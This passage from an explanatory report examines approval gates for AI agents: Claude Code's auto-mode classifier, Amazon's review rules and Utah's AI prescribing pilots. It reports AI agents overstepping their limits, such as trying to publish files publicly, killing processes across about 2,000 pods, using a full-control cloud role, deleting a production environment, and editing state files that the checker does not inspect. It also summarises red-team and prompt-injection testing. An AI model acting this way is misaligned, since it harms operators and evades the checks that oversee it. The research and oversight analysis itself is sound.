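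Retries add some risk too. If an agent tried three versions of a dangerous action and each had an independent 17 per cent chance of approval, at least one would be approved 43 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because a classifier that blocks one version is likely to block a similar one.

### Flagged sessions in real use

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3 per cent of those under manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it scored 7 or above, and the gap also appeared at every other level Anthropic tested.

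The comparison could mislead because Anthropic's safety systems may flag different proportions of sessions in the two modes. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm, and the systems flag all 63. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions, 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions are harmful. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because those sessions are longer and contain more activity that looks suspicious, the share is 2.4 per cent. The two modes would be equally dangerous, but the comparison would give the same result as Anthropic's.

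The bias could instead hide part of auto mode's advantage. The flagging rates would help determine which is true, but Anthropic did not publish them. A random sample of all sessions would help more, though it would need to be large because serious harm is rare.

### Deliberate attacks and three stopped actions

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode. Apollo spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

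Some of that improvement could come from fixes for the specific attacks Apollo had shared, so the result on attacks Anthropic never received is more informative. The classifier caught about half of the unshared attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Anthropic warns that the 7 per cent applies only to these attacks, which were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

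A second company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Little of this was due to the classifier, because only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any approval checks. In the same test, the evidence for automated approval was clearer at OpenAI, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19 per cent of the time with full access and 5.8 per cent of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer. Willison wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result. Outside researchers have since reported successful attacks on auto mode, according to Convective's *Is Claude Code Auto Mode Safe?*.

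Most of the incidents in this reference involved no attacker. Anthropic describes three such cases from its own offices, all of which were stopped. In the first, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In the second, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (units in which a cluster runs programs) and had queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account.

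The classifier blocked all three, and Claude either found a safer method or checked with the user. These examples show that auto mode can stop an agent that overreaches, much as the agent at PocketOS did, when an ordinary task goes wrong. Anthropic chose them, however, so they don't indicate how often auto mode succeeds.

### AmPermBench

The first independent test produced a much worse result. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 infrastructure tasks (AmPermBench), which involved cancelling jobs, restarting services, and deleting old branches and artifacts (files produced by earlier work). Each request made the user's goal clear but left the target, reach or risk of the action vague. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81 per cent of those that went beyond the permitted scope (confidence interval 74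 to 87 per cent).

Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which bypass the classifier. When the expected clean-up command was unavailable, agents often edited the files that recorded the system's state instead, with the same effect. On the artifact tasks, the miss rate reached 93 per cent. Anthropic exempts such edits because version control can reverse them, but restoring a file does not undo what a live system did after reading it.

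The exemption explains only some of the misses. Among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier approved 70 per cent of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 32 per cent of the authorised ones.

Ji and colleagues think their result is compatible with Anthropic's 17 per cent because the two tests used different work. Somebody had recognised Anthropic's dangerous cases as dangerous, and its harmless actions came from everyday programming, which a classifier can usually approve easily. AmPermBench consists of deletions, cancellations and restarts, where an authorised action and a forbidden one may differ only in whose file the agent deletes. A company whose agents mostly write code should expect results closer to Anthropic's, while one whose agents clean up shared servers should worry more about AmPermBench's.

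### Rules that nobody stated

A later study found a more specific reason for the high miss rate. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The automatic checkers approved 54, 93 and 80 per cent of the out-of-scope actions respectively. (These rates cover only actions that reached a checker, and each agent chose its own actions, so they do not rank the products.)

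In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment artifacts for a range of tickets. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own artifacts, but the user doesn't say so. The agent proposes to delete someone else's, and the checker approves. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

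These can reasonably count as the checker's mistakes. A careful colleague given the same request would probably ask whose artifacts to delete, and the owner of the deleted files would not care whether anyone had written the rule down.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to specify its scope, such as a particular owner, environment and component, and resubmitted the same actions.

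| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas making a classifier stricter usually reduces one and increases the other. Stating the scope also helped the agents, which proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 complete reruns.

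Claude Code's 67 per cent in this table and the 54 per cent above are both approval rates for the same 24 actions. The classifier approved 13 of them (54 per cent) during the original tasks, 10 in one repeat and 16 (67 per cent) in another, so some of its approvals depend on chance.

Replacing the checker with a stronger model did not help in the same way. Misses did not fall for Codex or Qwen Code. They fell from 10 to 1 of the 24 for Claude Code, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to run the second, slower check, and Claude Code blocks an action when the classifier gives no answer. Needless blocks on another set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

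Stating the scope does not remove every error. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, and neither Claude Code's checker nor Qwen Code's receives the earlier output that shows who owns the job. Codex's checker sometimes classified an action as unauthorised but approved it anyway because the damage would be small or reversible. In one run, it approved 16 of 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised and medium risk.

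The improvement is also a best case, because Yang and colleagues took their scope statements from the answer key. In a company, somebody would have to write and update these rules, and a person who knew to specify the owner might not have made a vague request. Standing rules for a whole team seem more realistic than expecting a hurried user to remember every restriction each time.

### How often agents guess

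A classifier has less to catch if the agent asks when a request is unclear. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents ask, using UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 kinds of infrastructure task. Each has 32 versions of the request, with the same environment and correct action. The versions differ in how clearly they state the intended action, how precisely they identify the target, and how much damage a mistake could do.

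The researchers ran five combinations of model and agent software with no approval gate. The agents acted on the wrong target or exceeded their scope in 27 to 46 per cent of all runs, and in 56 to 68 per cent of the runs in which they took any action.

Most of the errors came from vague targets. Of the runs in which the agent acted, 68 per cent were correct and stayed within scope when the request named its target exactly, but only 9 per cent were when it used a phrase such as "the old one", which could match several things. Agents acted about as often when a mistake would reach a shared or production system (64 per cent of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5 per cent). Designers of an approval gate therefore cannot assume that the agent will be more careful near production.

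Most of the models were small and are no longer current, so newer ones may guess less. The models already differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 44.5 per cent of its runs in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4, in another program, asked one in 1.7 per cent.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt explicitly relies on them. This suits long programming jobs, where a wrong guess wastes a little time, but it is the wrong approach to a vague request to delete something. In that case, asking a question is probably the easiest protection available, since the answer gives both the agent and the classifier the missing rule.

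### The new default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans on 14 August 2026. By late September, version 2.1.283 had extended the default to interactive terminal and code editor sessions in general (see also Aleinikov, 2026, *Claude Code Modes Compared*). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. People can still choose manual approval, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

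Auto mode is a clear improvement for the quarter of interactive sessions that had started with every check bypassed. Users under pressure to work quickly also seem less likely to turn it off than manual prompts, because it rarely interrupts and its block rate in the tester study stayed flat as sessions grew longer. Anthropic no longer charges users on those plans for the classifier's work, which removes another reason to switch it off. The company reports that people on its business plans who use auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes, though productive developers may have been quicker to adopt it.

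Exceptions are more likely to weaken the classifier's protection. After several blocks, Claude Code offers to draft a list of systems that the classifier should trust, based partly on commands from recent sessions. This can remove many false alarms, but the user must accept or discard the whole draft, and someone in the middle of a job has good reason to accept it. Developers can also add exceptions that override some of their organisation's rules. Anthropic advises administrators to put anything that must never happen in a separate "deny" list, which Claude Code applies before the classifier and developers cannot override.

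If a user writes "don't deploy until I review" in the conversation, the classifier treats this as a reason to block deployments. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which can remove the instruction, while a deny rule stays in force.

Anthropic's advice on production stayed the same after the default changed. In March it wrote that auto mode is not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August it still recommended that users review such changes themselves. Users who keep the default must now arrange that review by adding an "ask" rule, which makes Claude Code request approval for a particular kind of command even in auto mode. The rule matches the beginning of a command, so one for "git push" misses the same operation if the agent puts an option between the two words. For a firmer check, Anthropic recommends a hook, a small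 program that inspects the full text of each command before it runs.

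## Amazon's production changes: review by colleagues under pressure for speed

Many software companies already have people review changes to production, as Anthropic recommends. The reviewer is usually a colleague of whoever wrote the change, so the person waiting for the work to finish does not approve it. But colleagues have deadlines too, and agents give them more to review. Amazon tightened its review after an incident in December 2025, and reportedly again after several in March 2026. The company and the press disagree about how much AI was to blame.

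### How a change reaches production

Suppose an engineer at an online shop, or an agent working for one, changes how the checkout calculates delivery charges. The author submits the change as a pull request, which shows the old and new code together. A second engineer reads it and either approves it or sends it back. Automated tests run the new code on made-up orders and compare the results with the correct ones. If the change passes, someone merges it into the main version of the code.

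The second engineer who reviews a change may know something its author doesn't, for example that another program reads the same delivery charge. A company can also require a second person's approval for direct actions on production, such as deleting a server, so that no single person's credential is enough.

The change then reaches customers through a staged rollout. A deployment program installs it on perhaps 1 per cent of the servers and compares their error rate with that of the others. If the error rate stays normal, the program extends the change to 10 per cent of the servers, then half, then all. If the rate rises, the program reinstalls the previous version without waiting for a person to find the cause.

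Suppose the shop takes 100,000 orders an hour and the change makes one order in five fail. In half an hour, the change would ruin 10,000 orders if it ran on every server, but only about 100 if it ran on 1 per cent of them. Rare faults are harder to catch. The first stage would handle 500 orders, so if the change broke only one order in 10,000, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing a failure at that stage.

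Automatic reversal restores the old code but not any data that the new code has overwritten. The old version also has to be safe, unlike the one that Knight Capital's engineers restored in 2012. Some actions cannot be tried on a small part of the system first, such as deleting a whole environment, which an agent reportedly did at Amazon.

### Kiro and Cost Explorer, December 2025

Kiro is a programming agent made by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let it change a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was disrupted for 13 hours. The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter.

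Employees said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions. A second person would normally have had to approve such a change, but nobody did. The employees described an earlier disruption involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer, where there was also no second approval. A senior employee called the two outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

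Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that gave the engineer more access than intended. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one cost-management service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts.

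Amazon's and the employees' accounts are mostly compatible. The broad permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent chose to delete the environment. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but a person might not have chosen to. In its reply, Amazon called the interruption brief without giving its length, and did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment.

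They disagree more sharply about the earlier event. Amazon first told the newspaper that user error was the cause "in both instances", and that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the event affected only an internal system or another part of Amazon.

After the December incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access. This is sensible whichever account is right, because a colleague might have questioned either the permissions or the deletion. Amazon's wording doesn't make clear whether a colleague approves each change or only the access. If a colleague approves only the access, an agent could still take many harmful actions after a single approval.

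### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. For about six hours on 5 March, customers could not check out, see prices or view their accounts. Amazon attributed this outage to a faulty software deployment.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the site's infrastructure, asked staff to attend a normally optional weekly meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note describing a "trend of incidents" whose features included a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". The note also listed as a contributing factor new uses of generative AI that did not yet have fully established safeguards. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises later Financial Times reporting that the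 reference to AI-assisted changes was removed before the meeting.

Amazon said that only one of the incidents under review had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let one team's mistake affect more than it should have.

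The two accounts may partly describe different incidents. Amazon's reply covers a few outages in one week, while the original note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. An engineer could also have made the same mistake by reading the old wiki directly. Still, it is hard to accept that an incident was unrelated to AI when bad advice from an AI tool led to it, although the lack of containment explains why it spread so far.

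This incident also shows a weakness in having a person carry out an agent's suggestions. The person between the AI tool and production trusted its advice. A second reviewer would have helped only if they knew the wiki was out of date or checked the advice against another source.

### The new rules

According to the briefing note, junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that these engineers do not need such approval, and its public reply denies any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools.

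Other internal documents described a broader measure. According to Roytburg, CNBC reported that Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to deployments in the most critical parts of the shopping site. Business Insider reported that this was a 90-day programme for about 335 critical systems, in which two people had to review each change. Amazon's denial concerns only engineers who use AI tools, so it would be consistent with a rule that covers every change to these systems, whether or not the engineer used AI.

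A rule based on which system a change affects would also be easier to enforce, because the deployment software can check this automatically. A rule about AI-assisted changes depends on engineers reporting their use of AI, and engineers in a hurry have a reason not to report it.

The 90 days would have ended in June 2026, and it is unclear whether Amazon then kept the reviews, relaxed them or automated them. According to CNBC, Treadwell also planned more durable safeguards, including some that use agents. That June, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reported that Amazon's top security engineer considered human review of AI unreliable because people become inconsistent when they repeat the same check. This is one executive's general view and does not address the retail rules, but it suggests that Amazon may prefer automating review to adding more reviewers.

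### Pressure on authors and reviewers

Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked whether they did. A developer Bansal (2026) interviewed for the Guardian said that Kiro often produced flawed code, which she had to correct or discard. Managers were nonetheless telling staff that "speed is the number one priority".

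Amazon also cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units were handling more urgent incidents each day as a result. Amazon disputes that the job cuts caused more outages.

In October 2026, Amazon published a memo from its senior engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). They describe some of the company's own measures of work, namely counts of code changes, reviews and AI use, as "deeply flawed" and warn that these could do harm if managers turned them into targets. They prefer to judge work by long-term outcomes but acknowledge that these take time to appear and are hard to measure.

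The warning matters especially for review. If a manager rewards the number of reviews, an engineer who spends an hour finding a serious fault looks less productive than one who approves six changes in the same hour. Engineers who submit changes also have reason to choose the faster reviewer when they can.

### What happens when the number of changes doubles

Suppose ten engineers each have two hours a day for review and need 20 minutes per change. Together they can review 60 changes a day. Their team produces 48, so they keep up.

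Agents then double the number of changes to 96 a day, 36 more than the reviewers can handle. After a five-day week, 180 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait three working days for review. After four weeks, the backlog is 720 changes and the wait is 12 working days.

Even a smaller increase can cause long delays, because changes arrive unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, which treats the reviewers as one fast reviewer, the average time from submission to approval is

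W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of changes they can review in a day and λ is the number that arrive. With 48 arrivals and an eight-hour day, W is 40 minutes. If arrivals rise by 20 per cent, to 57.6 a day, W rises fivefold to 3 hours and 20 minutes. The formula applies only while λ is below μ. Beyond that, the queue grows without limit.

The team could review all 96 changes by spending 12.5 minutes on each instead of 20. Suppose, using invented figures, that one change in ten has a serious fault, and that reviewers catch 60 per cent of these faults in 20 minutes but only 40 per cent in 12.5 minutes. Before the agents arrived, 4.8 faulty changes a day went to review and about two reached the rollout. Now 9.6 go to review and nearly six reach the rollout, three times as many as before, although the number of changes has only doubled. If the authors correct and release the changes that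 reviewers send back, the share of releases with a serious fault rises only from 4 to 6 per cent, so a manager who looks at the percentage alone could underestimate the problem.

Requiring senior approval lengthens the queue. If only two of the ten engineers are senior, they can review 12 changes a day, so they could not keep up even with the original 48.

A team under this pressure could hire reviewers, slow the agents down or let software approve simple changes. If half of the 96 changes were text corrections that could safely skip human review, the reviewers would again have 48 a day to check. Automatic approval works only if the software sorts changes correctly, and an author who wants to avoid the queue has a reason to make a risky change look simple. The company could also reserve two-person review for its most critical systems, as Amazon reportedly did.

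### AI use and failed changes

The longest-running evidence comes from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software professionals about how their teams work. One of its measures is the change failure rate, the share of deployments that cause a problem needing immediate repair. From its 2024 survey, DORA estimated that a 25 per cent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2 per cent fall in delivery stability and a 1.5 per cent fall in throughput, or how fast teams deliver changes.

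DORA's 2025 report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, drew on nearly 5,000 responses. It found that greater AI use was by then associated with higher throughput, but still with less stable delivery. One would expect this if agents helped teams write more changes but testing and review did not keep up.

The survey doesn't prove that AI caused the failures. Teams under heavy pressure may adopt AI sooner and test less, and teams with unstable systems may turn to AI to help repair them. The answers are also self-reported, so respondents may have misjudged their AI use or their failures.

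Records from development tools don't rely on memory. In *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, analysed data from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more pull requests, but their review times were 91 per cent longer and they had 9 per cent more bugs per developer. The longer reviews fit the queue example. Again, heavy users may differ from other teams in other ways, and bug reports don't measure failed deployments.

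*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring cause. It compared open-source projects before and after they adopted the programming tool Cursor, and with similar projects that had not adopted it. Adoption brought a temporary increase in speed and lasting increases in code complexity and warnings from automated checks. The comparison accounts for constant differences between projects, but not for changes that coincide with adoption, such as a new push to release features. Complex code may also be harder to review without ever causing an outage.

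Amazon has records of both AI use and incidents, so it could provide better evidence. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* reports that the company stood by its statement that it had seen no compelling evidence of more incidents with AI tools, but gave no data for outsiders to check. A useful comparison would need changes made with and without AI that are similar in size and affect similar systems. Engineers may use AI more for routine work, which would make AI look safer than it is in a simple comparison.

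The same caution applies to AI's benefits. According to Terkowitz, Amazon has found that measures such as AI use and the number of code changes correlate well with the results it cares about. Terkowitz says this is partly because the teams that have embraced AI most deliver more, but those teams may already have been stronger.

### Vercel's approval on every merge

Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, reportedly still has a person approve every merge despite a high volume of changes. Software can easily enforce a rule without exceptions, and nobody has to argue about whether a change is too small to need review. Vercel's platform can also build a preview of a site for each pull request, so a reviewer can try the change as well as read the code. This helps reviewers catch visible faults, such as a broken checkout page, but helps less with mistakes in how the site stores its data.

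If every merge has an approval, people have not bypassed review, but they may not have read the changes carefully. To find out, a company could count how many faulty changes its reviewers stop and how many approved changes later have to be reversed. Reviewers who spend only a minute on a change of several hundred lines are probably not reading it.

### The November 2026 outages

Haste can also cause outages when no agent has touched production. In November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or caused by attackers, according to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

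Microsoft's outage on 11 November interrupted email, its Teams workplace software and its AI assistant, Copilot. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the company blamed it partly on a failed server upgrade and said that it did not stem from AI.

The Associated Press describes a less direct connection. AI tools are finding security flaws faster, and organisations are rushing to repair them before attackers can use them. A rushed repair can itself cause a failure. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching. AI may also have contributed to the other outages, but this has not been established.

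Security fixes put more pressure on review than most changes do, because waiting is also dangerous. If a rollout reaches 1, 10, 50 and then 100 per cent of servers at one-day intervals, half of the servers stay vulnerable for three days. A company that expects an attack within hours may decide to update every server at once, but then a faulty fix fails everywhere. Shortening the intervals to two hours would protect every server within six hours and still let the deployment program stop a fix that causes immediate errors. The faster rollout would be more likely to miss faults that take longer to appear, such as a program that slowly uses up a server's memory.

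## Gates set by outside authorities: Utah prescriptions and industrial control

Amazon wrote its own review rules and could relax them when they slowed work. In Utah, a company whose AI prescribes medicine needs the state's agreement before physicians can check less of the AI's work. Operators of power stations, waterworks and factories have had official but non-binding advice on AI since December 2025.

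### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Prescribing normally requires a licence. The Utah Code lets the state make an exception through a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which allows one company to use AI despite a rule that would impede it. Nolla Health, a start-up, began a one-year pilot under such an agreement on 5 October 2026.

Patients pay a $4.99 subscription, answer health questions and upload photographs of their face in different lighting, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The AI analyses the images and recommends a treatment. Patients check in every week, and a clinician takes over if the treatment isn't working.

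The AI can choose only from approved topical treatments. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid as examples. The AI may not order any oral medicine, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Fixed rules, called hard stops, make the system block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. Like a narrow credential, the list limits the harm from a bad choice, which may irritate a patient's skin but can't expose them to isotretinoin.

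Supervision is meant to loosen in three stages, which the company and the state describe differently. The company's version below comes from KSL and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

| Stage | Nolla's pilot as the press reported it | Pilots of this kind as the state describes them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
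| 2 | The AI prescribes for about 500 patients, and a physician reviews its decisions daily | Physicians review decisions weekly |
| 3 | A physician reviews a sample every week | Physicians audit at least 10 per cent every month |

(Becker's Hospital Review ends the second stage at the 500th patient overall, rather than after 500 more.)

In the state's version, a company can apply to leave the first stage only after physicians have agreed with the AI at least 95 per cent of the time and the AI has missed no hard stops "across hundreds of cases". A hundred patients would yield hundreds of cases only if they each received several prescriptions or if earlier tests also counted. The state's description also covers a physical therapy pilot, which may explain some of the mismatch. The binding terms for Nolla are in the safety protocol attached to its contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence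 Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). All the parties must sign a written approval for any change to that protocol.

Reviewing actions afterwards is more reasonable for acne prescriptions than for database changes, because acne creams act slowly. A patient who gets the wrong cream on Monday can stop using it on Tuesday, usually with nothing worse than sore skin. At PocketOS, a next-day review would have come after the database was gone. A monthly audit of prescriptions leaves much more time for harm, though the weekly check-ins might reveal a bad reaction sooner.

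### The earlier pilot for renewing medication

Utah's first prescribing pilot, with the start-up Doctronic, began in January 2026. Its AI renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs for chronic conditions, but cannot start a treatment, change one or handle controlled substances. In phase one, a physician approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, physicians check renewals soon afterwards, and in phase three they check random samples, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser phase two, in which the company checks only 10 per cent of cases.

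Fierce Healthcare also reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When a physician didn't agree, they asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. For 97 per cent of the recommendations, at least one physician found renewal appropriate. For every 1,000 requests, that means 720 recommended renewals, including about 65 that the first physician questioned and about 22 that neither physician accepted.

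The second figure could only be higher than the first, because only disputed renewals got a second opinion, which could find them correct after all. The choice of figure could decide whether a gate opens, since 91 per cent fails and 97 per cent passes the 95 per cent threshold that the state describes for Nolla's kind of pilot. Neither figure would meet the terms for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medication under a third agreement. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that Legion needs more than 98 per cent agreement over its first 250 cases and 99 per cent over the next 1,000.

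Doctronic's AI referred the other 28 per cent of requests to a physician, who considered the referral overly cautious in 31 per cent of those cases. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's chief executives, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If tuning turned all of the overly cautious referrals into renewals, the AI would renew about 12 per cent more prescriptions, and the 91 per cent agreement rate would not cover any of the additional renewals.

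So far the state has tightened this schedule. Originally, Doctronic could move to phase two after a total of 250 prescriptions, fewer than two per drug on the list. Nearly all of them could have been for common drugs, so the AI could have gained independence with drugs it had hardly handled. Now each group of medications needs its own 250 prescriptions, and the state must still approve the move. The state also removed flecainide (which treats irregular heart rhythms) and butalbital (a barbiturate that can be habit-forming) from the list. Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in phase one.

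### Supporters and medical critics

Supporters see the pilots mainly as a way to get treatment to people who would otherwise wait or go without. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, cites a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, would rather have dermatologists treat melanoma than spend their days on routine acne. For renewals, supporters argue that patients stop taking medicine when they cannot easily get more.

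About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* contained no robust evidence of these benefits, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found potential weaknesses, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users much less likely.

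In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members on 20 April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board demanded that the state suspend the pilot. Members felt blindsided because they learned of the pilot only after it had started, according to Medical Economics (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, explaining that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. The physician review was a good reason not to stop phase one, but the board was worried about the AI authorising renewals without enough clinical oversight, a concern that applies only to later phases. The board and the AI office have since formed a joint working group.

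Critics cited in ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* (2026) argue that a renewal is still a clinical decision, because the patient's condition may have changed or the drug may call for a recent blood test. They would limit autonomous AI to narrow, low-risk uses. Doctronic's list is broader and includes corticosteroids, hormones and drugs that prevent blood clots (Aaron and Robertson, *The First AI Drug Prescriber*, 2026). Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects to any autonomous renewal because software is not a licensed professional.

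Nolla's creams are much safer than drugs that affect clotting, but a renewal starts from a physician's earlier diagnosis, while Nolla's AI makes the first assessment. Separately, the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that it is unclear whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

### What 100 or 500 clean cases can prove

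Suppose a fraction p of the AI's prescriptions are faulty, and that faults occur independently. The chance of seeing none in n prescriptions is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A clean record is still reasonably compatible with any fault rate that would produce one at least 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest such rate, approximately 3/n. After 100 clean cases, the fault rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, and after 500, 0.6 per cent. If the AI then wrote 10,000 prescriptions, those rates would mean 300 and 60 faulty ones.

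A threshold for agreement is weaker still, since it tolerates some disagreement. An AI that physicians would agree with 93 per cent of the time in the long run would still have a 29 per cent chance of reaching 95 per cent agreement in 100 cases. Over 500 cases, the chance falls to about 4 per cent.

The third stage is better at catching an AI that has become very bad than one that makes occasional mistakes. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a month, 1 per cent of them are faulty, and a physician audits the state's minimum of 10 per cent. The chance that a sample of 20 contains at least one fault is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. On average, the physician would find the first fault after five and a half months, by which time about 11 patients would have received a faulty prescription. If the physician checked 20 every week instead, the average wait would be five and a half weeks,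 and two or three patients would be affected.

All of this assumes that the physician recognises every fault on sight. If physicians recognise only half of them, the chance of finding a fault in a sample of 20 falls below 10 per cent, and the true fault rate could still be 6 per cent even if they find none in the first 100 cases.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula gives every fault the same weight, whether it causes a rash or a death. Like a rare fault in the online shop's rollout, a severe harm that occurs once in 10,000 prescriptions would probably not appear among the first 500. Ruling out a rate that high with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 prescriptions with no such harm. The pilot is too small for that, so Nolla's patients depend more on the restricted list than on the staged review for protection from rare severe harm.

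The number of relevant cases may also be far smaller than n. Suppose 5 per cent of applicants should trigger a hard stop. A test with 500 applicants would then include 25 such cases, and a system that caught them all could still miss up to 11 per cent of such cases in the long run. A test with 100 applicants would include only five, and a system that caught all five could still miss up to 45 per cent. Testers can add more of these cases without risk to patients by inventing applicants who should trigger a hard stop, much as a company plants dangerous commands to test its reviewers.

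If Nolla changed its model after 300 patients, those cases would be evidence only about the old model. Another 200 clean cases would support a limit of 1.5 per cent for the new one, not the 0.6 per cent that 500 would support. Even a small update could matter, because it can improve most decisions and make a few worse. The safest rule would be to restart the count after every update, but that would give the company a reason to delay useful repairs. A compromise would be to rerun a fixed set of old cases and return to full review if the new model's decisions differed by more than an agreed amount.

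The mix of patients can change too. Fadul hopes the service will one day treat patients as young as 13, and results from adults would be weak evidence about patients that young.

The reviewer may also lack enough information. Doctronic's physicians judged renewals on what the AI had gathered, so a patient who forgot to mention kidney disease could mislead both the AI and the physician. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health records. Finally, reviewers may grow less careful, as Claude Code's users did even though no schedule called for it.

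The state has one protection that doesn't depend on samples. Companies must report a critical failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full physician review. This protection works quickly, but only if somebody connects the harm to the prescription and reports it.

### Sending plant data out without a way back in

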